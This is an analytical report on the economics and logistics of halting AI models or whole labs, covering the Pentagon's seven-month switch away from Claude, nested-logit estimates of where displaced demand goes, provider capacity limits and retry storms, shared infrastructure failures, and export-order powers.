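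The change took a little over seven months. Hegseth had allowed six, until 27 August, but later memos moved the deadline to 2 September and then to 29 September. In March, some users had warned that a replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

### Why it took months, and what it cost

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that changing the model takes minutes, even on a classified network, but that retraining the people who relied on Claude would probably take far longer. A contractor told Air Force Times that recertifying systems could take months. Some military users deliberately delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle.

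Palantir had built Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so replacing Claude took more than changing the model's name. According to Parameter, Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software with another company's AI. Some staff went back to searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had handled, and developers elsewhere in the Pentagon were frustrated at losing Claude Code.

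Paperwork delayed the cut-off by weeks. The Pentagon's chief information officer issued the final 180-day instruction on 2 April, but the Air Force issued its own one-page order only on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

Contractors could not easily comply, because software companies often build on one another's products. Breaking Defense notes that a user may not know that an application depends on Claude. The chain of suppliers that makes switching easy can also hide which lab's model is in use, so a company may have to investigate its suppliers before it can obey a ban. No published count shows how many contractors removed Claude or what they chose instead. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that some contractors were already cutting ties with Anthropic.

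No one has published a total cost either. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and Palantir's contracts related to Maven exceed $1 billion, but neither figure measures what it cost to replace Claude. A full estimate would need to include new licences, recertification, rebuilt software, retraining and slower work by staff in the meantime.

Accounts conflict over how good the replacements are. Michael told reporters that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to present the change as a success. A contractor who spoke to Air Force Times called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave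 inconsistent answers to the same question. None of the three offered test results.

A Pentagon official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the military's unclassified AI platform, where staff can't build agents or connect the AI to their email, so much of the gap would probably remain if Claude were available there. The ban removed Claude only from the department's systems and contracts, so the official could still buy it privately.

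### Why neither case tests the halt of a lab

| | Export order, June 2026 | Pentagon's ban |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone | All Claude models, for the Pentagon and work on its contracts |
| Warning | A few hours at most | Six months, later extended |
| Length | 19 days for most users | Indefinite |
| Could users still get the same model? | No | Yes, outside military work |
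| Known substitutes | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several open-weight models | ChatGPT and Grok |
| What Anthropic still offered | Its other models, to everyone | All its public models, to everyone else |

The June case is good evidence of how quickly a lab can withdraw a closed-weight model. The hosts stopped serving the model within hours, and routing software could not restore access. The case is much weaker evidence of what customers do when they lose AI, because few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and those that had could return to the model they had used the week before. Anthropic was also promising to restore access as soon as possible, so many customers had good reason to wait rather than move to another lab.

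If Anthropic had stopped all its models, including Opus 4.8, OpenRouter's customers would have had to move more than 5 trillion tokens a week to other labs, about 18% of the traffic in the analysis. Vercel's customers would have had to replace models that received 61% of their spending, and more than 70% in areas where mistakes are expensive, such as coding agents. They might have found the work harder to move than the token counts suggest, because many were already paying much more for Claude although the same router offered cheaper models.

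The Pentagon's case comes closer in one respect, because the department lost every Claude model and had to turn to other labs. But it was a single customer with months to prepare, and several large labs were eager for its business. If Anthropic had closed altogether, the Pentagon would have competed with companies around the world for the same substitutes, and it could not have kept Claude running on its classified networks for seven months while it arranged them.

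## Estimating where the demand for a halted model goes

No published records show which suppliers customers moved to after losing Claude in 2026, so anyone studying the displaced demand has to estimate where it went. Economists have methods for this because proposed mergers raise a similar question: if one company's product became more expensive or disappeared, how many of its customers would switch to the other company?

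### Diversion ratios and the outside option

A diversion ratio is the share of a removed product's demand that goes to one alternative. Suppose a lab that handled 1,000 requests an hour stops. If one rival gains 600 requests an hour as a result and another gains 250, the diversion ratios to them are 60% and 25%. The remaining 15% goes to the outside option, which is anything a customer might do other than use a product in the data. A programmer might write the code by hand, drop the project, or buy AI from a seller the data don't cover.

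A government that wants to reduce AI use would need to know which of these the programmer did, and it can't learn that from the ratio alone.

Economists often measure diversion after a small price rise. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines the diversion ratio from product k to product j as the demand that j gains divided by the demand that k loses when k's price rises slightly. Removing k may give a different ratio. A small price rise drives away the customers who cared least about the product, while a removal also displaces those who would have paid far more to keep it. These customers may have different second choices from the first group, or no acceptable alternative.

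### What new models displaced

Nobody seems to have measured where users go after a major AI model is removed. The nearest evidence comes from model releases. When a new model takes its users mainly from one older model, many of them would presumably return to the older one if the new one were removed.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as many tokens as 3.7 Sonnet gained. Claude 4 Sonnet later took usage from 3.7 Sonnet in the same way, although many customers stayed with 3.7. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o.

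Other releases appeared to take almost no traffic from existing models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon had more traffic than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them declined. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week of its release in August 2025, while Claude 4 Sonnet's traffic continued on its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok enlarged the market. The model was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool, so some of its use might have stopped if xAI had withdrawn it.

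These charts could easily miss some displacement. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied, and in a market growing that fast, a model can lose many customers while its total usage still rises. Some of the apparent growth may also have been customers moving from other sellers. A developer who had been buying from Google directly and opened an OpenRouter account to try Gemini would look like new demand. Fradkin has to assume that releases don't move people on to or off the router.

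The Sonnet results are still useful evidence about the halt of one model. Its users would probably switch to another model from the same lab, as most developers in Kim's migration study did. The results are much less useful for the halt of a whole lab, which would stop the lab's other models too.

### How far customers already divide their use

A customer who already uses models from two labs can switch more easily when one lab's model is halted. Fradkin found that popular applications on OpenRouter used a mixture of models. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the most tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But an application has many users, and each might use only one model.

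Azure's records are better for this purpose because they cover individual firms. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several (multi-homing) rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms put over 90% of their usage on one model, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. The researchers think most firms were experimenting rather than relying on several models.

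These figures could understate or overstate how ready firms are for a halt. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm that used GPT-4o there and Claude on Amazon's cloud would count as having one model. A firm with several models from one lab would count as using several, as in Datadog's survey.

Diversion also depends on the task. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used much more capable models than translators did, with average scores of 0.51 and 0.32 on an index whose best model scored above 0.7. A translator could therefore have replaced a halted model with almost any other on the market. Use was also more concentrated within most tasks than overall. Programming was about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal competitors, so a halt that affected a modest share of total traffic might have removed most programmers' first choice. Demirer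 and colleagues again report that no model dominates across uses in the 2026 version of their study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

### Lisk's study of OpenRouter

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates substitution across the whole router instead of one release at a time. The supervised paper, from New York University's business school, seems to contain the only published estimate of its kind.

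Lisk used logit, a standard family of demand models that score each product's appeal and convert the scores into market shares. In plain logit, a removed product's customers move to the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares. If Claude stopped, a model with 20% of the market would gain twice as many of Claude's customers as a model with 10%, even if the smaller one was much more like Claude. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) calls this the central limitation of plain logit. Nested logit relaxes it by sorting products into groups and letting customers switch more readily within a group than between groups. Lisk grouped models into open-weight and closed-weight.

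The parameter σ (sigma) measures how strongly the groups matter. When σ is zero, the groups make no difference and the formula reduces to plain logit. As σ approaches one, customers who lose a product almost always switch to another in the same group. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.87.

The data cover 27 weeks, from late August 2025 to late February 2026, and 53 models from 11 labs that together handled about 95% of OpenRouter's tokens. Individual models almost never changed price, so Lisk could not measure how customers responded to price changes at that level. Lisk therefore grouped each lab's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value), which gave 20 products whose average prices did change. But a product's average price can fall because customers moved to the cheaper models within it, even if the lab cut no prices.

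According to the estimates, when one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, and use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. The effect within the group is about 15 times as large, but that ratio is imprecise. Resampling the weeks gave a range of 10 to 49, and the paper's robustness tables list 13.4 for the same specification. The ratio also compares effects on single products, so it doesn't mean that 15 out of 16 displaced customers stay in their group.

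A strong boundary between the groups is a little surprising, because switching models on a router requires only a new model name. Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed-weight ones with similar benchmark scores. They suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about reputation, privacy and support.

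### A worked example

Lisk's estimates can be turned into diversion ratios. Lisk assumes that OpenRouter's customers make up half of the market, so the outside option has a share of 0.5. Open-weight models handled 21.3% of tokens in the sample and closed-weight models 78.7%, so their shares of the whole market are 0.1065 and 0.3935.

Now suppose that a lab with 30% of closed-weight use stops all its models. It had 0.3 × 0.3935, or about 11.8%, of the market. If s_g is the closed group's share before the halt and s(j|g) is the halted lab's share of that group, the group's new share is

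s_g(1 − s(j|g))^(1−σ) / [s_g(1 − s(j|g))^(1−σ) + 1 − s_g]

The term (1 − s(j|g))^(1−σ) is the fraction of the group's appeal that remains after the halt, which here is 0.7^0.22, or 0.9245. The halted model accounted for 30% of the group's use, but losing it reduces the group's appeal by less than 8%, because most of the displaced customers regard the remaining closed-weight models as good substitutes.

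Multiplying 0.3935 by 0.9245 gives 0.3638, and dividing that by 0.3638 + 0.6065 gives a new group share of 0.3749. The surviving closed labs had 0.2754 before the halt, so they gain 0.0995, or 84% of the halted lab's share. Open-weight models and the outside option each grow by about 3%, which gives open-weight models 3% of the halted lab's demand and the much larger outside option 13%.

The halted lab handled nearly a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, yet the router's total would fall by only about 3%.

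The result is very different if every closed lab stops. Their customers divide between open-weight models and the outside option in proportion to their shares, 0.1065 and 0.5, so about 18% switch to open-weight models and 82% take the outside option. The value of σ does not affect this split, because no closed-weight models remain for customers to prefer. OpenRouter loses 65% of its traffic.

The table repeats both calculations under other assumptions. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

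| Assumptions | One closed lab halts: to other closed models | To open models | Outside | All closed labs halt: to open models | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisk's main estimate (σ = 0.78, outside share 50%) | 84% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 82% |
| Groups make no difference (σ = 0) | 31% | 12% | 57% | 18% | 82% |
| Weaker groups (σ = 0.5) | 65% | 6% | 29% | 18% | 82% |
| Smaller outside share (σ = 0.82, outside share 33%) | 90% | 3% | 7% | 30% | 70% |
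| Open models have 60% of the router's tokens (σ = 0.78, outside share 50%) | 80% | 8% | 13% | 38% | 63% |

### Why these percentages are only illustrations

The outside share of 50% is an assumption, since OpenRouter's records don't cover people who don't use it. Lisk re-estimated σ with other values. An outside share of one third gave 0.82, close to the main result. At 60% the estimate rose to 0.92, and at two thirds it went above one, which is invalid under the theory. So the method works only if the outside option is fairly small, but it is probably very large. MIT Sloan reports research by Nagle and Yue that put OpenRouter at about 1% of world spending on running AI models in mid-2025. If the outside option includes all the AI that people buy elsewhere, its share is closer to 99%.

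This matters most for the halt of every closed lab. The estimate that 82% of demand would go outside doesn't necessarily mean AI use would collapse, because it follows directly from the assumed outside share of 50%. With an outside share of one third, the estimate would be 70%. Some of those customers would try to buy AI elsewhere, but the halt would also have closed many of those sellers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's own services. These customers might then rent an open-weight model from another host or stop using AI. We can't tell from Lisk's data how many would do each.

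When only one lab stops, some of the 13% who leave OpenRouter would go straight to another lab. If the other assumptions hold, the share who stop using AI would therefore be smaller than 13%.

Lisk also estimated how customers respond to prices, and the example uses the result to predict how they would respond to a removal. The formula gives a similar split of lost demand in both cases because it treats customers as alike apart from random differences in taste. With the same numbers, a small price rise by the lab would send 82% of its lost demand to other closed-weight models, 3% to open-weight ones and 15% outside. But real companies that have built their software around one lab's model might ignore a price rise, yet be unable to replace the model quickly if it were removed.

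The estimate of σ may also be too high. Prices affect demand, but demand also affects prices, so Lisk had to find variables that affect demand only through a product's price and its position within its group. Two of the four variables count rival products, which makes them unreliable if new products attract customers directly, as they can. *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets* (2026) compared methods on enrolment in competing plans and found that using such counts inflated σ and overstated how many customers stay within a group. Nobody has shown that the same happened on OpenRouter. If the true value of σ were 0.5, about 65% of a halted lab's demand would go to other closed labs instead of 84%. If it were 0.3, about half would.

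Lisk also groups models without regard to which lab made them. If one Claude model stopped, the formula would spread its users over all closed-weight products according to their size, whereas the Sonnet releases suggest that most would choose another Claude model. The example therefore suits the halt of a whole lab better than the withdrawal of one model. It also places no limit on how many new customers the remaining labs can take on.

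The conclusion that other closed labs would receive most of a halted closed lab's demand is therefore fairly robust, at least for OpenRouter's customers in the period Lisk studied. The estimate for a halt of all closed labs, however, depends almost entirely on an assumption.

### Open-weight models since Lisk's sample

Lisk's sample ended in February 2026, and OpenRouter's traffic has changed greatly since. The open-weight share was never very stable. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after the success of Grok Code Fast 1. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over roughly the same year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

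By August 2026, Chinese models handled more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic and American models about 30%, down from about 70% a year earlier, according to an investor's opinion column, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026). 60% is also a reasonable rough figure for the open-weight share, although some Chinese models are not open-weight and some American ones are.

The last row of the table uses that figure. If one closed lab stops, the result hardly changes, with open-weight models getting 8% of its demand instead of 3%. If all closed labs stop, open-weight models get 38% instead of 18%, because the figure makes them much larger relative to the assumed outside option.

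That row keeps σ at 0.78, which may no longer be right. If the boundary between the groups had disappeared, open-weight models would get 32% of a single halted lab's demand, and other closed-weight models only 15%. Chinese models have grown rapidly, but much of that growth probably came from new work rather than from customers who gave up American models, so it doesn't show that customers now cross the boundary freely. American models grew too, from roughly 2.3 trillion tokens a week in late August 2025 (70% of the 3.2 trillion in Lisk's first week) to at least 6 trillion a year later (30% of the more than 20 trillion in Minevich's column). Some of the new work that went to Chinese models would have gone to closed-weight models if the open ones had been worse, but we can't tell how much from the totals. Nobody seems to have re-estimated σ with data from after February, and the true diversion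 to open-weight models could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 32%.

The hypothetical lab in the example now closely resembles Anthropic. Minevich puts Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens, which is 30% of the tokens that go to closed-weight models, but Anthropic received about half of all spending on the router. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (short for "state of the art"), puts Claude Fable 5 at $20 per million tokens and the router's six most popular models at an average of 50 cents. If a Fable 5 customer moved the same amount of work to one of those models at the average price, diversion measured in tokens would be 100%, while spending would fall by more than 97%. The estimates in the table are based on tokens, so they would not reflect the drop in spending.

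### What a displaced user loses

A customer who switches to an open-weight model may get weaker answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding how long ago a publicly available closed-weight model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. If every closed lab stopped, users of the best model would fall back to the level available about three months earlier.

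Customers who can't use Chinese models would go back further, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Three months may understate the loss, because other measures show a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which it compares to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

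Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that in October only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, beat its score of 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53. Kimi did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported that after more than 17,500 sessions Kimi was first among open-weight models but 13th overall, so all twelve models above it were closed-weight. If one lab were halted, its customers could still choose among the rest of those twelve, and many would probably lose less that way than by moving to Kimi.

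Nearly all customers would need a host to run Kimi, because its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold.

Most of OpenRouter's traffic would lose little quality in such a switch. Tunguz found that between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one available that week. In August, the six models that handled 80% of the volume averaged about 77% of the top score. If a halt stopped one of those six, its users could get better answers from a stronger open-weight model, though usually at a higher price. The switch would mainly hurt the minority who pay for the best model for work such as software architecture and security design. That minority is probably larger outside OpenRouter, because customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google don't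 appear in its data.

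## Whether the remaining providers can take the traffic

Estimates of diversion assume that the lab a displaced customer chooses has the capacity to serve them. Models run on expensive chips that may already be busy, so some customers would find a suitable substitute and still get errors from it.

### A lab with 30% of demand stops

Suppose a lab that handles 30% of all requests stops, and each of the others can handle 10% more than it does now. The others were answering 70 of every 100 requests, so together they can take on 7 more. Even if every displaced customer is ready to switch, 23 of every 100 requests go unanswered until somebody adds capacity or higher prices drive some customers away.

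If a lab with 30% of demand stops, the remaining labs need spare capacity equal to 43% of their current traffic (30 ÷ 70) to absorb all of it. If their spare capacity is 10% of current traffic, they can replace a lab with at most about 9% of demand.

Whose requests fail depends on whom the remaining providers serve first. If they favour existing customers, they answer fewer than a quarter of requests from the halted lab's customers, and everyone else is unaffected. If they treat all customers alike, 23% of requests fail across the whole market, including those from people who never used the halted lab.

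The figure of 7 is a best case, reached only if the displaced traffic goes wherever there is room. Say the three remaining labs handle 40, 20 and 10 requests, so they have room for 4, 2 and 1 more. If every displaced customer picks the largest lab and has no other backup, that lab answers 4 extra requests while the other two have idle chips. A router would do better, because it tries another host after a rejection.

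The shortage also depends on the time of day, because providers need enough chips for their busiest hour. If the 10% headroom applies to that hour, the remaining labs can handle 77% of the old peak, and the shortage disappears whenever total demand is below that level. A company could process a large batch of documents overnight, but customer-service chats need immediate replies.

### How providers ration their capacity

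Rate limits usually apply to each account, so a company with a small backup account may be unable to move all its traffic there, even if the provider has spare chips. It would have to ask for a higher limit at the same time as many others. Some large customers reserve capacity in advance and pay for it whether or not they use it, which protects them but leaves less for newcomers.

A provider can hold excess requests in a queue, but this only helps with short surges. If 110 requests arrive each second and the provider can answer 100, the queue grows by 10 a second. After five minutes, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 30 seconds to reach the front. Programs with a 30-second timeout then start timing out. Unless the provider drops the expired requests from the queue, it uses its chips to produce answers that nobody will read.

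If the shortage lasts, the provider can turn away new customers or raise its prices. A provider that expects its rival to return soon might prefer to turn new customers away, since a price rise would also annoy its regular customers.

The leading labs seem to have had little spare capacity in early 2026. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic had been rationing access as its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. It had lowered some subscribers' Claude Code limits at peak hours. In May, Anthropic removed that restriction, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models, crediting new computing deals. Until then, it had been short of chips even without a rival's customers to serve.

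OpenAI had a smaller problem on 4 March. According to OpenAI (2026), an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to its models. API errors rose for about half an hour, so OpenAI probably had less spare capacity than it had lost.

No lab seems to publish its spare capacity, and all of this evidence is at least six months old. The 10% in the example is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher now that more chips have come online.

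### How quickly the gap could close

Anthropic's largest source of relief was SpaceX, which agreed to rent it all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic expected to get more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month. SpaceX could provide it that quickly because the data centre was already running and SpaceX had trouble using it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month in rent.

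Capacity that companies have yet to build takes longer. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and its agreement with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom starts to deliver only in 2027.

The quickest source of new capacity after a halt might be the chips the halted lab was using. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, much of it in other companies' data centres. If Anthropic closed permanently, the chips' owners would have good reason to rent them to its rivals or run other models on them. Much of the 23-point shortage could then disappear within weeks or months. In a temporary halt, the lab would probably keep paying for the chips so that it could restart, and the shortage would last longer.

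### Retries can more than double the load

Customers' software may make the shortage worse by retrying failed requests. A program that retries up to three times can send four requests in place of one. If each attempt has the same chance f of failing, the average number of attempts is 1 + f + f² + f³, which is 1.875 when half of them fail and 4 when all of them do.

In the example above, customers want 100 answers and the remaining labs can supply 77. Without retries, 23% of attempts fail. With retries, rejected requests are sent again, which raises the failure rate and causes more retries. A request is lost only if all four attempts fail, and 23 in every 100 requests must be lost, so the failure rate per attempt, f, stops rising when f⁴ = 0.23. That gives f = 0.69 and an average of 1 + 0.69 + 0.48 + 0.33 = 2.5 attempts per request.

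The labs now receive 250 requests where they would have received 100, and they still answer only 77, so 69% of attempts fail instead of 23%. This assumes that every program retries three times and that the labs choose at random which requests to answer. If rejecting a request took much computing power, the labs would answer fewer than 77.

Retries also multiply when several programs in the chain make them. If an application retries a failed request three times, and its gateway retries each of the application's four attempts three times, one click can produce 16 requests to the same provider. *FailureAtlas* describes cascading retry storms of this general kind as a fault of simple failover systems. Circuit breakers reduce the problem.

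Displaced requests can also take more work at first, because the new provider has none of the customer's cached text.

OpenAI once changed its internal routing and sent a small part of its capacity far more web traffic than it intended. The overload left affected users unable to load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes. Engineers ended the outage by sending the traffic back to its original destination, which wouldn't be possible if a halt had closed that destination.

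### Whether outages have spilled over

If the remaining providers have little spare capacity, a big outage at one lab should cause errors at others. People have suspected this several times, but nobody seems to have published traffic figures that show it.

The suspicion that one provider's outage can overload others goes back at least to 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all failed on the same morning. A news report reposted on the forum MalwareTips suggested that Claude and Perplexity might have received too much traffic because ChatGPT was down. The error messages make this plausible but don't confirm it. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), Perplexity's site displayed an over-capacity message, which fits a rush of displaced users, while Claude's showed a fault in displaying the page. But ChatGPT's page also cited a lack of capacity, and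 people leaving ChatGPT can't have caused that.

Better evidence for overload comes from early March 2026, when many people left ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to put its models on US defence networks, and Claude rose to the top of the app stores. AI Scroll's *Claude Goes Down* (2026) cites Axios figures that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% and its paid subscribers had more than doubled. Claude then failed for part of a morning. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the new users may help explain the outage, which is plausible given how short of chips Anthropic was at the time. But the figures are for users, not requests, and the new users arrived over days or longer. If ChatGPT had closed suddenly, Claude would have faced many more new users at once.

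The largest known overlap of outages was on 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops Grok, gave the most specific explanation. The table combines the times and causes reported by WIRED, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

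| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | Fix at 8:17 am, incident closed at 9:15 am | A routing error |

Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That period runs from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's, so it includes time after OpenAI had put its fix in place. The overlap before the fix lasted 34 minutes.

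Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had brought ChatGPT down. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overwhelmed ChatGPT, and the timing fits, because ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and as its earlier mistake showed, such an error can cause an outage without any new users. Google recorded no incident, though some people had trouble with Gemini, which could have been another sign of spillover.

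The evidence for spillover between labs is weak. Opus 4.8 had eight minutes of errors after Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, but that evidence is about as weak, and those customers stayed within one lab. Outages are also a poor test of a long halt, because many people will wait an hour or two for a service to return before they try another. Companies that run routers could settle the question by publishing minute-by-minute request counts and error rates for each lab during an outage.

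### Providers that fail together

A backup is also useless if the cause of the first failure disables it too. If three providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down at once for one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year. A shared fault that disables all three 0.1% of the time raises that to nearly nine hours a year.

With the shared fault, a third provider is hardly worth adding. It cuts the expected time without service only from 9.6 hours a year to 8.8, whereas with independent failures it would cut it from 53 minutes to 32 seconds.

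By the same arithmetic, three independent services would take about 65 years to accumulate the 34 minutes of joint failure seen on 3 September. The 1% rate is only an assumption, and people notice coincidences and forget the many days when one service fails alone. Still, the overlap is good reason to look for a common cause, at least for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other.

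The outage in Memphis is the obvious candidate for a cause shared by those two. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for that outage, and Anthropic rents Colossus 1 in the same city. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes Claude's errors as code 529 ("overloaded"), which is what customers would see if Anthropic had suddenly lost many of its chips. But Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and has not named the site of its infrastructure problem. It's also unclear whether Colossus 1 failed, since SpaceXAI had moved its own training to Colossus 2 before the deal.

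If Memphis was the cause, Anthropic's other data centres couldn't take over the work of the one it lost, and Anthropic would have been even less able to take on a rival's customers.

Companies can also share a network supplier. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted a large number of them. OpenAI (2025) reported errors on its websites, including ChatGPT's, for about three hours that morning. It blamed a faulty configuration at an outside networking provider that it didn't name, though the time and description match Cloudflare's outage. OpenAI's API and mobile apps kept working, so applications that called the models directly didn't need a backup, but people using ChatGPT in a browser did.

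A fault at an outside supplier can affect more than one AI provider. In October 2025 an error at another company disrupted Claude's apps and API for two and a half hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, the error exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic didn't name the supplier there, so customers couldn't check whether their backup provider relied on it too.

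No complete list of what the labs, hosts and routers share seems to exist. The table shows some of the known overlaps as of late 2026.

| Shared company | What could fail together |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok and part of Anthropic's computing capacity |
| Amazon | Claude, GPT-6 Astra and gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, and part of Anthropic's own service |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models and Claude on Azure |
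| Google | Gemini, Claude on Vertex, and part of Anthropic's own service |
| Cloudflare | Every model that a customer reaches through its gateway |
| OpenRouter | Every model that its customers reach through it, and Hugging Face's chat requests |

Hosts can share software as well as suppliers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four kinds, including faults in the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Many hosts of open-weight models use the same few open-source engines, so a bad update to one engine could disable several hosts at once. A model with 20 hosts on OpenRouter may therefore have far fewer than 20 independent backups.

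The right backup depends on whether a lab or a cloud provider stops. A company that uses both Claude and GPT-6 Astra through Amazon Bedrock could keep working if either lab halted its model, but an Amazon outage would cut off both. Using Claude on Amazon and GPT-6 Astra on Azure would cover either event, if the company's account on the backup cloud had a high enough rate limit to carry all its work.

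## Making a halt reach routers, resellers and rival providers

A lab can cut off a closed-weight model at every host, and so at every router and reseller, but it can't recall an open-weight model or stop customers from switching to a rival's model. A government could try to close these gaps by halting several labs together or by regulating the companies between labs and customers. Most of the powers it would need are narrow, disputed or only proposed.

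### What the June order required

The export order of June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, but it did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. American citizens and permanent residents in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

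Export lawyers call such a letter an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses these notices to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The regulation Lutnick cited, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS inform companies individually or publish a general notice. BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so the requirement came close to a ban.

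No similar letter to a host or router has become public. Amazon revoked access at Anthropic's request, so it probably acted under its contract. Vercel and LLM Gateway gave different reasons for stopping, but both had lost their supply anyway. A host that had kept serving foreign customers would still have taken a risk, because US export rules also penalise companies that knowingly help others break them.

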